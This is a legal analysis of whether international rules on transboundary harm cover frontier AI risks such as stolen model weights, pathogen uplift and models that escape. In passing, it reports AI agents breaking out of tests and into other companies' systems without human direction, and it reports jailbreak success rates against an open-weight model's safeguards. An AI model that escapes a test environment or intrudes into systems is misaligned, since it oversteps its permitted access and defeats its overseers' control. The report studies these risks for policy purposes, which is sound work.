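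Case A is the hardest to classify. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 is not a high probability, and $2 billion of damage is serious but not obviously disastrous. A host state could argue that case A falls between the two kinds of risk that article 2(a) names. Its opponent would have to argue that the article also covers risks between the two, or show that the chance of theft is above 2%, or that a thief with a frontier model could attack many hospitals and power companies at once.

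The legal test involves more than whether the average harm in the last row is large. Suppose a factory's fumes reliably cost a neighbouring country $10 million a year, spread so thinly over a million farms that no farmer could detect the loss. The average harm is the same as in case A, but perhaps none of it is significant, and states have to tolerate harm that isn't significant. Calculating expected value would also require a rate of exchange between deaths, money and damaged rivers, which the Articles don't provide. The definition doesn't subtract the activity's benefits. Those matter later, when governments discuss which precautions would be fair.

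### The chance of theft

Public records of thefts can't supply the figure in the first row of the table, because a victim may never notice that someone has copied a file, and a company that does notice has reasons not to announce it. Most of the available evidence is about how hard theft would be.

The best-known public study of the problem, published by the American research institute RAND in 2024, described 38 distinct ways of getting at a model's weights and concluded that defending them against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. The leak shows how quickly a developer can lose control of weights once more people have access, but it is only weak evidence of how well developers guard weights they have never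 shared.

AI has also made it cheaper to break into computer systems. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the corrected browser reaches users. The model used those fixes to identify the original flaws and build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files, passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to their accounts from any user who loaded a malicious web page. Employees of AI companies also use browsers, so similar attacks could reach them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into an AI company's systems without human direction.

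The same abilities help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, so theft does not necessarily become more likely every month. The risk also cannot be calculated by multiplying the chance of theft by an average chance of misuse, because both depend on who the thief is. A major intelligence service is best able to steal weights and might well use them for cyberattacks, but it has little reason to release a disease that would reach its own population. Most people who might want to release one are much less able to steal weights. For case B, the most likely route is probably that a capable thief steals the weights and then sells them or loses control of them.

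### What a thief could do with the model

Cyber abilities are the easiest part of the chain to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for the British government since 2023. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded about 50% of the time on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measured progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

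These tests are somewhat easier than real attacks. The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack involves 32 steps that would take a human expert perhaps 20 hours. But nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A well-staffed bank would therefore be harder to attack than the scores suggest, though many hospitals and town councils would not be.

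So a thief who wants to do significant damage with a stolen frontier model very probably can, and the uncertainty in case A is whether the theft will happen and what the thief will intend. In case C, which doesn't require a theft, the probability is no longer speculative, because models have already broken out of one test and into other companies' systems. The remaining question is whether the next incident would cause more than trivial damage.

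The evidence on biology is alarming but harder to convert into a probability. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that a non-expert with an AI model was almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as one with only the internet, and that AISI tested this in a real laboratory. But if the initial chance is very small, multiplying it by five still leaves it small, and a good protocol is only one of the things a person needs to make a pathogen. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. One of OpenAI's models has since reached that level of capability.

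The most authoritative survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more reserved. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a member of its advisory panel. It found that general-purpose models can write laboratory instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong. But it found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk of weapons production, given the practical obstacles, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

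Article 2(a) does not require a high probability when the potential harm is disastrous, so that uncertainty need not defeat an injured state's claim in case B. The state would need to show a real chance of disaster, supported by tests that a properly informed observer would take seriously, and it probably could. The host state's best factual argument is that the chance is very low rather than merely low, and the commentary does not address whether a very low chance is enough.

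### Open models a few months behind

The host state could reply more simply that a theft makes little difference if anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later.

This reply has good factual support. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the leading models with published weights trail closed ones, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

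The gap seems slightly wider for cyber abilities. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months by placing GLM-5.3 on the group's own cyber index in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes later tests in which a model whose weights came out in November did about as well as a closed model from June. There is less evidence on biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind on both cyber and biology, and the model refused none of the dangerous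 tasks it was set.

Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers training partly towards the public tests would produce this pattern. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Half a year is still a reasonable rough estimate of the lag.

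A six-month lag is quite long at this pace. If the length of cyber tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months ahead can manage tasks about 2.4 times as long. Defenders can also use the time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to praise its own caution. But AISI, which has no such stake, also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A thief who took the weights in the first week would have had the model while most of those vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

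The published lags also start from the day a closed model is publicly released. The weights most worth stealing may belong to an unreleased model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For such a model, the head start is longer by the time the company has kept it private.

A hazard that lasts only months can still count. The Articles set no minimum duration, and the International Law Commission wrote that they apply to activities "as carried out from time to time". For example, a contractor who stores explosives near a border for one summer is carrying out a hazardous activity that summer. In addition, a developer that releases a new model every few months always has weights on its servers that nobody can yet download, so its storage of weights is continuously hazardous even if each set is hazardous only for a while.

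The open-weight lag affects the estimated size of the risk from the theft. In the invented example for case B, suppose that misuse was equally likely at any time in the two years after the theft, and that an equivalent open model appeared after six months. Only a quarter of the risk would then be due to the theft, and the yearly chance would fall from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200,000. Even after this large reduction, the chance would still be within about a factor of two of the target for a large release from a reactor.

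The reply is still strongest in case B. A group planning to make a pathogen can usually wait six months, and biology has no equivalent of the 10,000 software vulnerabilities that have been or can be fixed. The thief loses most by waiting in case A.

In case D the risk depends on whether the developer is the first to publish weights at that level of ability. A developer that publishes weights no better than those already available adds very little risk, and its host state should be able to say so. A developer that is first to publish weights with a new level of ability ends the lag for everybody, so its host state cannot rely on that lag. Trained refusals would not contain the danger either. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting round the safeguards of GLM-5.3, they succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time.

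The reply is also somewhat circular. It allows one state to neglect security because a company in another state will soon publish something similar, and it allows the second state to do nothing because others are close behind. If both arguments worked, no state would have any obligation to the others. The International Court of Justice did not accept comparable reasoning in its 2025 climate opinion, where every state could point to the others' emissions.

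### Acting before the probability is known

The evidence on theft and pathogens is still thin enough that a cautious government might say it will act once it has a probability estimate. The usual answer is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle covers risks of unknown size, so it does not make a risk known to be minute count as a large one.

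Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, have built the fullest case that precaution obliges states to regulate AI. They are concerned with human extinction, not with stolen weights. Their argument has six steps:

1. Many experts think advanced AI could end humanity, and there is no scientific consensus on how likely that is, so nobody can responsibly treat the chance as zero.
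2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
3. It applies outside environmental law, to public health and to dangerous technologies in general.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely excuse them if they do.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from serious but uncertain threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
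6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now.

Most readers could accept the first step, which requires only a chance above zero. The second is harder to accept. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) observed that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend towards" making it part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite both statements in their notes, along with writers who think the principle has since become custom.

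The evidence offered for the third step is a set of treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a WTO agreement that lets governments restrict food imports provisionally when the science is incomplete, and a ruling that precaution is a general principle of European Union law. These sources show that states often agree to be cautious about health, but not that they must be cautious about subjects they have no agreement on. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law, and at least one specialist, Arie Trouwborst, concluded in 2007 that general international law confines the principle to the environment.

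The fourth step is stronger than it first appears. The seabed chamber tied precaution to due diligence, holding that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Some lawyers, James Crawford among them, have instead read the precautionary principle as a defence that a state can raise against a trade complaint if it restricts a product before the science is settled. But in its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), the Institute of International Law, the world's leading association of international lawyers, endorsed a link similar to the chamber's. Under these rules, due diligence includes appropriate precautionary measures wherever an activity may entail a risk of serious or irreversible harm. The resolution also repeats the two-part definition of risk in article 2(a) almost word for word.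 However, it is not binding, and it covers only the environment of areas such as the high seas.

Precaution does not require developers to prove that their models are safe. Druzin and colleagues consider such a requirement logical, because the developer has most of the information, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty before it but did not reverse the burden of proof.

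Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law in the fifth step partly because it has courts and committees that will hear complaints. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as a waste tip or a reservoir near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies, and has endorsed precaution, though in a passage about the environment and climate. However, when the European Court considers whether the police should have protected a particular person, it requires a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues regard that test as too narrow for dangers to a whole society. They also rely on a case in which islanders complained to the Committee about Australia's response to rising seas. The Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years ahead,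 but the majority found no violation of the right to life.

The claim about people abroad is the weakest part for this report's purposes, and cases A to D depend on it most. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can answer for environmental damage to people outside its territory. In April 2024, however, the European Court decided a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 33 states. It refused to hold that a state has human rights obligations towards people in other countries merely because emissions from its territory affect them. If someone used stolen weights to harm a patient in a foreign hospital, the patient's claim would face the same objection.

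Even if all five steps held, critics would say that the sixth leaves out the downsides of regulation. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative. In another well-known objection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because restricting a technology also has dangers. For example, delaying a model that can find security flaws would leave those flaws open for longer. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and that the Rio version covers only cost-effective measures. That answer is fair for a measure such as locking the server room, but much less persuasive for a halt to AI development.

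Weight escape is in some ways an easier case for precaution than extinction. The evidence consists of measured abilities and actual break-ins, and AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once the weights of a model with dangerous abilities are public. The measures are also less demanding, since better security does not require anyone to stop building models. But both cases face the same legal difficulty, which is that the firmest authority for precaution comes from rulings about the sea and other parts of the environment. Until a court applies precaution beyond the environment, an injured state would do better to use it to support the narrower claim that a government with plausible signs that a developer is guarding dangerous weights badly must investigate without waiting for a theft.

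## Whether the harm must come through physical consequences

The 2001 Articles cover a risk, however large and well documented, only if the harm would come about through the activity's "physical consequences". Smelters and dams clearly meet this criterion. For frontier AI development it is the hardest of the four to meet, because a model is a file of numbers, and most of the argument depends on paragraphs 16 and 17 of the commentary to article 1.

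### What the two paragraphs require

According to paragraph 16, the members of the International Law Commission wanted to keep the topic manageable, so they agreed to leave out harm from state policies "in monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". Suppose a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbour's currency collapses, causing companies there to fail and people to lose their homes. The harm is significant, but governments make decisions like this all the time, and none would agree to consult every affected neighbour first. The Commission thought the most effective way to exclude such cases was to require physical consequences across the border "which, in turn, result in significant harm".

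The words "in turn" mean that the physical consequence causes the harm, so the harm itself can be financial. If burning oil from a refinery closes a foreign port, the lost income of the port's merchants can count as harm.

Some effects of AI are excluded. If a new model puts translators in another country out of work, the harm is socio-economic, even though a company rather than a government caused it. By contrast, covering a break-in at a hospital does not require regulating interest rates, so the stated purpose of paragraph 16 gives no reason to exclude cases A to D.

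Paragraph 17 is the main obstacle to covering AI. It requires a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad, and it limits that link to consequences that stem, or could stem, from "the very nature" of the activity or situation. The requirement that most weakens the case for covering AI is that the activities must "themselves have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality". The paragraph gives the example of stockpiled weapons.

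AI development has a physical quality. Developers train frontier models in data centres, which can use as much electricity as a city and often need a lot of water for cooling. If a data centre drained a shared river, or its gas turbines sent fumes over a border, the harm would meet the requirement, and the neighbouring state could invoke the Articles much as it would against a paper mill. But the host state's resulting duties would concern only water and fumes, so it could fulfil them even if the developer left its model weights on a badly protected server. If thieves stole the weights and used them to attack a hospital, that harm would not meet the requirement, because it would not flow from the physical quality of AI development.

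### The stockpiled weapons

The Commission wrote that stockpiling weapons does not in itself lead to their "belligerent use". Yet stockpiling may still be a hazardous activity, because the stored materials are explosive or incendiary and so carry "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure". The Articles therefore cover the risk of an accidental fire or explosion at the stockpile, but not the risk that the weapons will be used in war.

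The Commission's word "entail" is slightly odd. Storing shells doesn't entail that they will explode by accident any more than it entails that they will be used in an invasion, and article 1 requires only a risk. The contrast must be between a risk that comes from the material itself and a risk that depends on what somebody decides. Old ammunition can detonate even if everyone leaves it alone, but someone has to decide to use it in an invasion.

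Stored model weights are dangerous only if someone decides to use them for harm. A drive that holds a dangerous model can catch fire, but the model does not make the fire worse. On this comparison, cases A, B and D look like belligerent use, since no harm occurs until a thief or a stranger decides to cause it.

The comparison is inexact, because "belligerent use" most naturally means that the owner goes to war, and international law has separate rules on that. The Commission did not discuss thieves who steal explosives from a poorly guarded depot and blow up a bridge in the next country. An injured state could reasonably call such a theft a misadventure and argue that the theft of weights is one too. That argument would still have a gap, because the explosives destroy the bridge through exactly the properties that the Commission mentioned, while stolen weights do their damage through the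 operation of a program.

Case C is closer to the exploding depot, because nobody decides to attack anyone. Target practice may be an even closer military example. According to the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), France halted military target practice near the Swiss border in 1892 until it had taken steps to avoid accidental injury on the other side. The tests from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 also involved something dangerous, and their organisers did not intend to harm outsiders. Unlike an escaped model, however, a stray bullet is a physical object.

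### How the requirement got into the text

The physical limit was present in some form from the start, but its wording and the reasons for it changed. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on international liability for injurious consequences* (1978), written when the Commission took up the topic, listed the materials the group expected to draw on, such as the rules on atomic energy, outer space and pollution of the sea. It described their shared concern as how states use "their physical environment".

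Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, then proposed a scope clause that did not require physical consequences. The draft in the International Law Commission's *1735th Meeting* (1982) covered activities that may cause "loss or injury to persons or things" in another state. Read literally, the clause would have covered hacking a foreign hospital, and quite possibly setting an interest rate that caused severe losses abroad.

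Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, an analysis of states' duties over AI, quote Quentin-Baxter's 1983 report as evidence that the topic was always broad. He wrote that nobody ever meant to reduce it to ecology, "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory". This shows that he had more than pollution in mind, but it supports including AI less than it seems to, because refusing to narrow the topic to one subcategory of physical uses assumes that physical uses were the subject. The same report describes the obligation as one concerning "physical transboundary harm", in a passage that Barboza (1986) quotes in *First Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*. Quentin-Baxter therefore wanted the topic to cover a broad range of physical uses of territory, such as dams, rockets and firing ranges.

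Barboza, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter as special rapporteur, confined the topic to physical activities causing physical harm because state practice was "insufficiently developed in other areas". This reason does not appear in the final commentary. He accepted the limit only as a point of departure, depending on how the topic developed, so the scope could widen if state practice grew in those areas. The following year, in a correction printed in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2041st meeting* (1987), he described the causal order he had in mind. Physical events had to have social repercussions, and their consequences had to "adversely" affect people, objects or the use of areas in another state.

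By 1996 the commentary included the stockpile example. It also required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". Both phrases were still there when the International Law Commission (1998) adopted the first-reading articles, the provisional version it sends to governments for comment. Neither is in the 2001 commentary. The operative words of article 1 stayed the same throughout.

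These cuts help an injured state's case, but only a little. The older version seems to require something like gravity or combustion and to rule out human decisions, and the final version no longer does so expressly. But "policy decision" suggests a government setting interest rates or going to war, so the phrase may never have applied to a thief. The Commission also kept the weapons example, which draws much the same distinction without the phrase. The drafters may have cut "natural law" simply because to a lawyer it means a branch of moral philosophy. The 2001 commentary does not explain either cut.

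### Three readings and four cases

A tribunal could understand the requirement of physical consequences in three ways. On the strict reading, information has no hazardous physical property, so what a model does can never make its development a hazardous activity. On the middle reading, it is enough that the chain of events ends in physical damage. On the broad reading, the requirement was a drafting convenience that lawyers may now drop.

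| | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: cyberattacks with stolen weights | Outside | Inside if, say, hospital equipment or a power grid fails; outside if the attackers only take money or data | Inside |
| Case B: a pathogen | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Case C: a model breaks into foreign systems | Outside, though it comes closest | Depends on the damage, as in case A | Inside |
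| Case D: published weights | Outside | Depends on what the user does with them | Inside |

"Inside" here means only that the case meets the physical-consequences requirement. The risk must still be large enough, and in cases A, B and D the host state can also dispute causation by objecting that somebody else chose to do the harm.

### The strict reading

The case for the strict reading can begin with the point that the danger of a model's weights lies in their content and not in the physical properties of the device that stores them, as it does with dynamite, whose danger comes from the material itself. Weights copied from a tape to a solid-state drive are just as dangerous as before. If they are then overwritten with random numbers, the danger disappears, although the drive is the same.

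Cases A, B and D fail immediately. The injured state has a better reply in case C, because a running model is a physical process. Current flows through chips, signals travel along a cable, and a machine in another country physically changes. These steps seem to form an unbroken physical link.

Electrical signals alone cannot satisfy the requirement of physical consequences. Telephone calls and bank transfers also involve such signals, and news of an interest-rate decision reaches foreign markets by cable. If the signals were enough, every activity in a modern economy would meet the requirement, including the monetary policies that the Commission adopted it to exclude.

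The strict reading also fits paragraph 17 better than its rivals do, but it depends on a condition that article 1 does not contain. The article requires that harm come through physical consequences. Only the commentary adds that the activity must have a physical quality and that the consequences must flow from that quality. Lawyers give the commentary a lot of weight because the Commission wrote both texts. Still, a tribunal could decide that the commentary narrows the article further than its words require, especially if the narrow result seemed arbitrary.

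### A virus, its sequence and a worm

A requirement that harm come through physical consequences might be arbitrary, as biological hazards illustrate. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from drains at the Pirbright research site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. If the farms had been in another country, the harm would clearly have come through physical consequences. The International Law Commission's 1996 working group also named the ability to manipulate "organisms and micro-organisms" among the developments that called for international rules.

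Yet a virus is also dangerous largely because of the information it carries. The weakened type 1 polio virus in oral vaccine differs from its dangerous parent in fewer than a hundred of about 7,400 genetic letters, and the two contain practically the same chemicals in the same amounts. Changing the content removes most of the danger, as overwriting a model's weights does. The test that seemed to show that weights are not a physical hazard would therefore give partly the same result for polio, so it cannot be right to ask only whether the danger lies in the content. It makes more sense to ask whether the content is in a form that acts.

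A leaked sequence is not in such a form, because a text file containing the polio genome cannot infect anyone. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook in New York made live poliovirus from the published sequence using mail-order DNA, but this took expertise, equipment and a decision to do it. Under the strict reading, the Articles cover the laboratory leak but not the leaked sequence. Most people would probably find that reasonable, even if they also wanted some other law to restrict dangerous sequences.

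A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help, is much harder to reconcile with the strict reading. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that spread far more aggressively than he had intended. It kept reinfecting the same machines and slowed thousands of computers until they were nearly useless. After the release, the harm required no further human decision, and it was as much an accident as a depot explosion. The worm behaved like a biological virus in almost every respect, except that it had no physical form.

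If such a worm escaped from a research laboratory and stopped the ventilators in a foreign hospital, the strict reading would exclude it but include a virus that killed the same patients. The requirement is meant to keep matters such as monetary policy out of the Articles, and excluding the worm does nothing to serve that purpose. This is probably the best argument against the strict reading, and it does not depend on any claim about AI.

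Weights stored on a disk are like the sequence, but once someone runs them with access to a network, they are more like the virus or the worm. Case C therefore resembles the leak at Pirbright. In cases A, B and D, a file leaves the developer's control, and someone still has to run it. That step is much easier than making a virus from its sequence, which takes skilled laboratory work. Running stored weights is a routine job on a rented server, and the model can then do a large part of the skilled work itself.

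### The middle reading

A lawyer for the injured state would do best to start with the wording of article 1. If a cyberattack stops a ventilator, the stopped ventilator is a physical consequence and the patient's death is the resulting harm. The event also fits Barboza's 1987 description, since it adversely affects people and objects in another state. The general commentary helps a little too, because the Commission reasoned there that operators must do all they can to prevent harm now that people can trace the chain between an activity and its effects, including "several intermediate links". The chain from a server through a thief's rented chips to a hospital is long, but its length alone does not disqualify it. The host state could reply that the same passage calls the chain a "physical link", which suggests every part of it must be physical.

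On this reading the result for case A depends on the target, which seems strange. If the same thieves used the same model to attack a bank and a hospital, the Articles would cover only the harm to the hospital. This would matter a great deal if the Articles decided who gets compensation, but it matters less for prevention, which depends on the risk an activity involves beforehand. A model good enough to attack a bank can probably attack a hospital too, so storing its weights involves a risk of physical consequences, and securing the server protects both the bank and the hospital.

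The bank's losses would not count towards the threshold of risk, though. In the invented example for case A, a successful theft led to $2 billion of damage. If half of that was stolen money and lost data, the injured state could use only the other $1 billion to argue that the risk was significant, and case A was already difficult to classify at the full amount. A lawyer might try to include the excluded half by arguing that deleting data is physical damage because it changes the disk, but that reasoning would again imply that every electrical signal counts.

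The serious objection to the middle reading is that it covers too much. When the central bank's decision wrecks the neighbour's economy, hospitals there may close and patients may die. Those deaths are physical harm, so if physical harm at the end of a causal chain is enough, the middle reading covers the same policies that paragraph 16 excludes.

A defender of the middle reading therefore needs an extra limit. The most promising is that the damage must come from the operation of some thing, such as an organism, a machine or a program, and not from people's responses to prices, incentives or news. An interest rate causes damage by changing what investors decide, while malware acts on the ventilator. This limit excludes monetary policy, includes the worm, and follows Barboza's order, in which the physical event comes before the social repercussions. It would also treat a damaging version of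 case C as the same general kind of hazard as a leak.

The Commission did not write this limit down, and the limit would not settle every case. In May 2021 criminals used a malicious program to lock the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of petrol. Most people would blame the program for the shortage, since the company had little choice. But a host state would certainly blame the company's decision, and a tribunal would have to draw a line somewhere between a manager's decision to shut a pipeline and an investor's decision to sell a currency.

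Even so, the middle reading with this limit is arguably what the requirement ought to mean. It serves the purpose the Commission gave for the requirement, and it avoids treating a virus and a worm differently for no good reason. It is weaker than the strict reading as an account of what the Commission wrote, because it has to set aside the sentence about physical quality. A government advising a developer today should expect a tribunal that follows the commentary closely to adopt the strict reading, but it would be unwise to rely on that outcome if a model had just shut down a foreign power grid.

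### The broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading can cite the drafters' own reasons. The Commission adopted the physical limit for the sake of a manageable topic, and Barboza had earlier defended it by pointing to a lack of state practice. Neither reason implies that non-physical harm is harmless or that states may ignore it. The Commission also admitted that it "cannot forecast all the possible future forms" of transboundary harm. (That admission comes in a passage about where harm can occur, for example on foreign ships and drilling platforms on the high seas, so it is thin support for covering a new kind of cause.)

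The limit to physical consequences still applies, although dropping it would have the attractive result that all four cases qualify, including the emptied bank accounts in case A. The drafters adopted the limit for convenience, but it still binds, just as a court will reject a late appeal even though filing deadlines exist for convenience. The Commission kept the words "physical consequences" in article 1 in 1996, 1998 and 2001, when it could easily have removed them, and governments have been discussing the text in that form for a quarter of a century.

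Coco and Dias want a broad duty of care for AI, but even they do not defend this reading of the Articles. They accept that "for practical purposes" the Articles concern only physical uses of territory with adverse physical effects abroad, and argue that the customary no-harm rule extends further. They overstate the limit slightly. The wording they attribute to paragraph 16 does not appear there, and the paragraph requires physical consequences without requiring that the harm itself be physical. But they are right to separate the Articles from custom, because dropping the requirement altogether means proposing an amendment to the Articles or making a claim about custom, not interpreting article 1.

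### Would textbooks become hazardous?

Host states and publishers could also object that weights are information, like a microbiology textbook, a chemistry lecture or a paper that describes a flaw in a web browser. Someone abroad could use any of these to do harm. If that makes releasing weights a hazardous activity, then publishing the textbook is one too, and article 6 would require the government to authorise it in advance. Requiring such authorisation for scientific publications would be hard to reconcile with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers" and allows only limited restrictions.

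The objection to the broad reading also applies to the middle reading, because when someone learns chemistry from a book and builds a bomb, the chain of events ends in physical damage.

The threshold of risk keeps nearly all books and papers outside the Articles, which exclude activities with a very low probability of significant harm. A standard textbook, for example, adds almost nothing to what a criminal could learn elsewhere. But the threshold doesn't exclude every paper. In 2012 the Dutch government treated a scientific manuscript somewhat like a dangerous good when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between ferrets. It then granted the licence. If risk were the only test, any paper that seemed alarming enough could fall under the Articles, and scientists would have good reason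 to worry about who decides.

It is not very reassuring that the Articles require only due diligence and do not ban anything, because a textbook would still need a licence, even if one would normally be granted.

The best reply distinguishes information that tells a person how to do something from a working tool that does it. A book on locksmithing can teach a reader to open a lock, while a machine that opens locks by itself is a tool, even if its maker can send the design by email. Model weights are closer to the machine, because hardly anyone can learn to hack by reading them, but anyone with a suitable server can run the model and have it attempt the hacking. Together with the threshold of risk, this distinction would bring in a dangerous worm and a model that can attack hospitals, while leaving out the textbook, the lecture and Fouchier's paper.

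A drawback of the distinction is that it also covers the small programs security researchers routinely publish to demonstrate vulnerabilities, since those are working tools too. The threshold would exclude most, but not necessarily all, of these programs, because each usually exploits one flaw that the software's maker has already fixed.

It is also much less convincing in case B. When a model helps someone make a pathogen by explaining a procedure and correcting mistakes, it does what a textbook or tutor does, and the person still has to do the laboratory work. AISI's finding that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol suggests that the model is a very effective tutor, but that doesn't answer the objection from free information, which is about the kind of help the model gives. In case B the harm is unquestionably physical, but the model's contribution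 looks most like speech. In case A the model works as a tool, but much of the harm may be purely financial. The injured state can fairly hope to avoid both difficulties only in case C, and only if the model that broke out did some physical damage.

The objection will have the most political force in Case D, because developers who publish weights often describe it as publishing research, and outside scientists do learn from the weights. The distinction between reading and running at least allows a government to let the developer publish a paper explaining how it trained the model, but still require an assessment before the weights go online.

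## Harm done through another person's choice or by the model itself

In cases A and B, a thief takes the model's weights, and the thief or a later holder, not the developer, chooses to break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. The host state will reply that those people did the harm, and that it cannot be held responsible for criminals it neither hired nor controlled.

That reply is good if the injured state accuses the host state of the attack itself. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for private people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua* (1986) the United States had financed, trained and supplied the contra rebels, yet the Court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because it lacked proof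 that the United States had effective control of the operations. A government that merely failed to make a company lock up its servers has done far less for the thieves. (If the thief is a foreign intelligence service that uses the weights itself, its own state answers for the attack.)

The reply is much weaker if the injured state complains of the host state's own carelessness. In November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran. The Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but held Iran responsible for doing nothing to protect the embassy. The militants' free choice did not excuse Iran, because the duty to guard an embassy exists in case somebody chooses to attack it. A duty to guard model weights would exist for the same reason.

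The injured state still has to show that a duty to guard weights exists. Iran's duty came from treaties that expressly require states to protect embassies against intruders. The 2001 Articles contain nothing so specific, and the stockpiled-weapons passage suggests that the Commission had accidents in mind. So the injured state needs examples of a state that had to keep dangerous things from people who would misuse them, and a famous one dates from the 1860s.

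### The *Alabama*

Britain declared itself neutral soon after the American Civil War began in 1861. The Confederacy had few shipyards, so its agents ordered ships in Britain. By the summer of 1862, the Laird yard at Birkenhead, across the river from Liverpool, was finishing a fast steamer that it called number 290. The American consul in Liverpool collected sworn statements that this was a Confederate warship. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, passed the evidence to the British government, along with a barrister's opinion that the case for seizing the ship could hardly be stronger. The papers lay for several days at the house of a government law officer who had suffered a mental breakdown. His colleagues advised detention on 29 July, as the ship was leaving Liverpool, supposedly on a trial run.

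The steamer left unarmed because British law forbade arming ships for foreign wars. Supply vessels brought its guns to the Azores, where it became the *Alabama*. Over the next two years it captured some 65 ships, nearly all merchant vessels, and burned most of them. An American warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

After the war the United States demanded compensation, and under the Treaty of Washington (1871) the two governments sent the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. The United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one, and the United States chose Adams. The treaty also set the rules the arbitrators had to apply. A neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" would make war on a friendly state, and to stop such a ship from leaving. It also could not let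 either side use its ports to get more weapons or recruit men.

On 14 September 1872 the tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. All five arbitrators, including the British one, found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*. Britain had received clear warnings but acted too late. Its pursuit of the ship failed, and several British colonies later let the ship into their ports when they could have seized it. Four of the five arbitrators also found Britain at fault over a second ship, the *Florida*. The tribunal held Britain responsible in both cases even though Confederate captains had chosen to burn the merchant ships.

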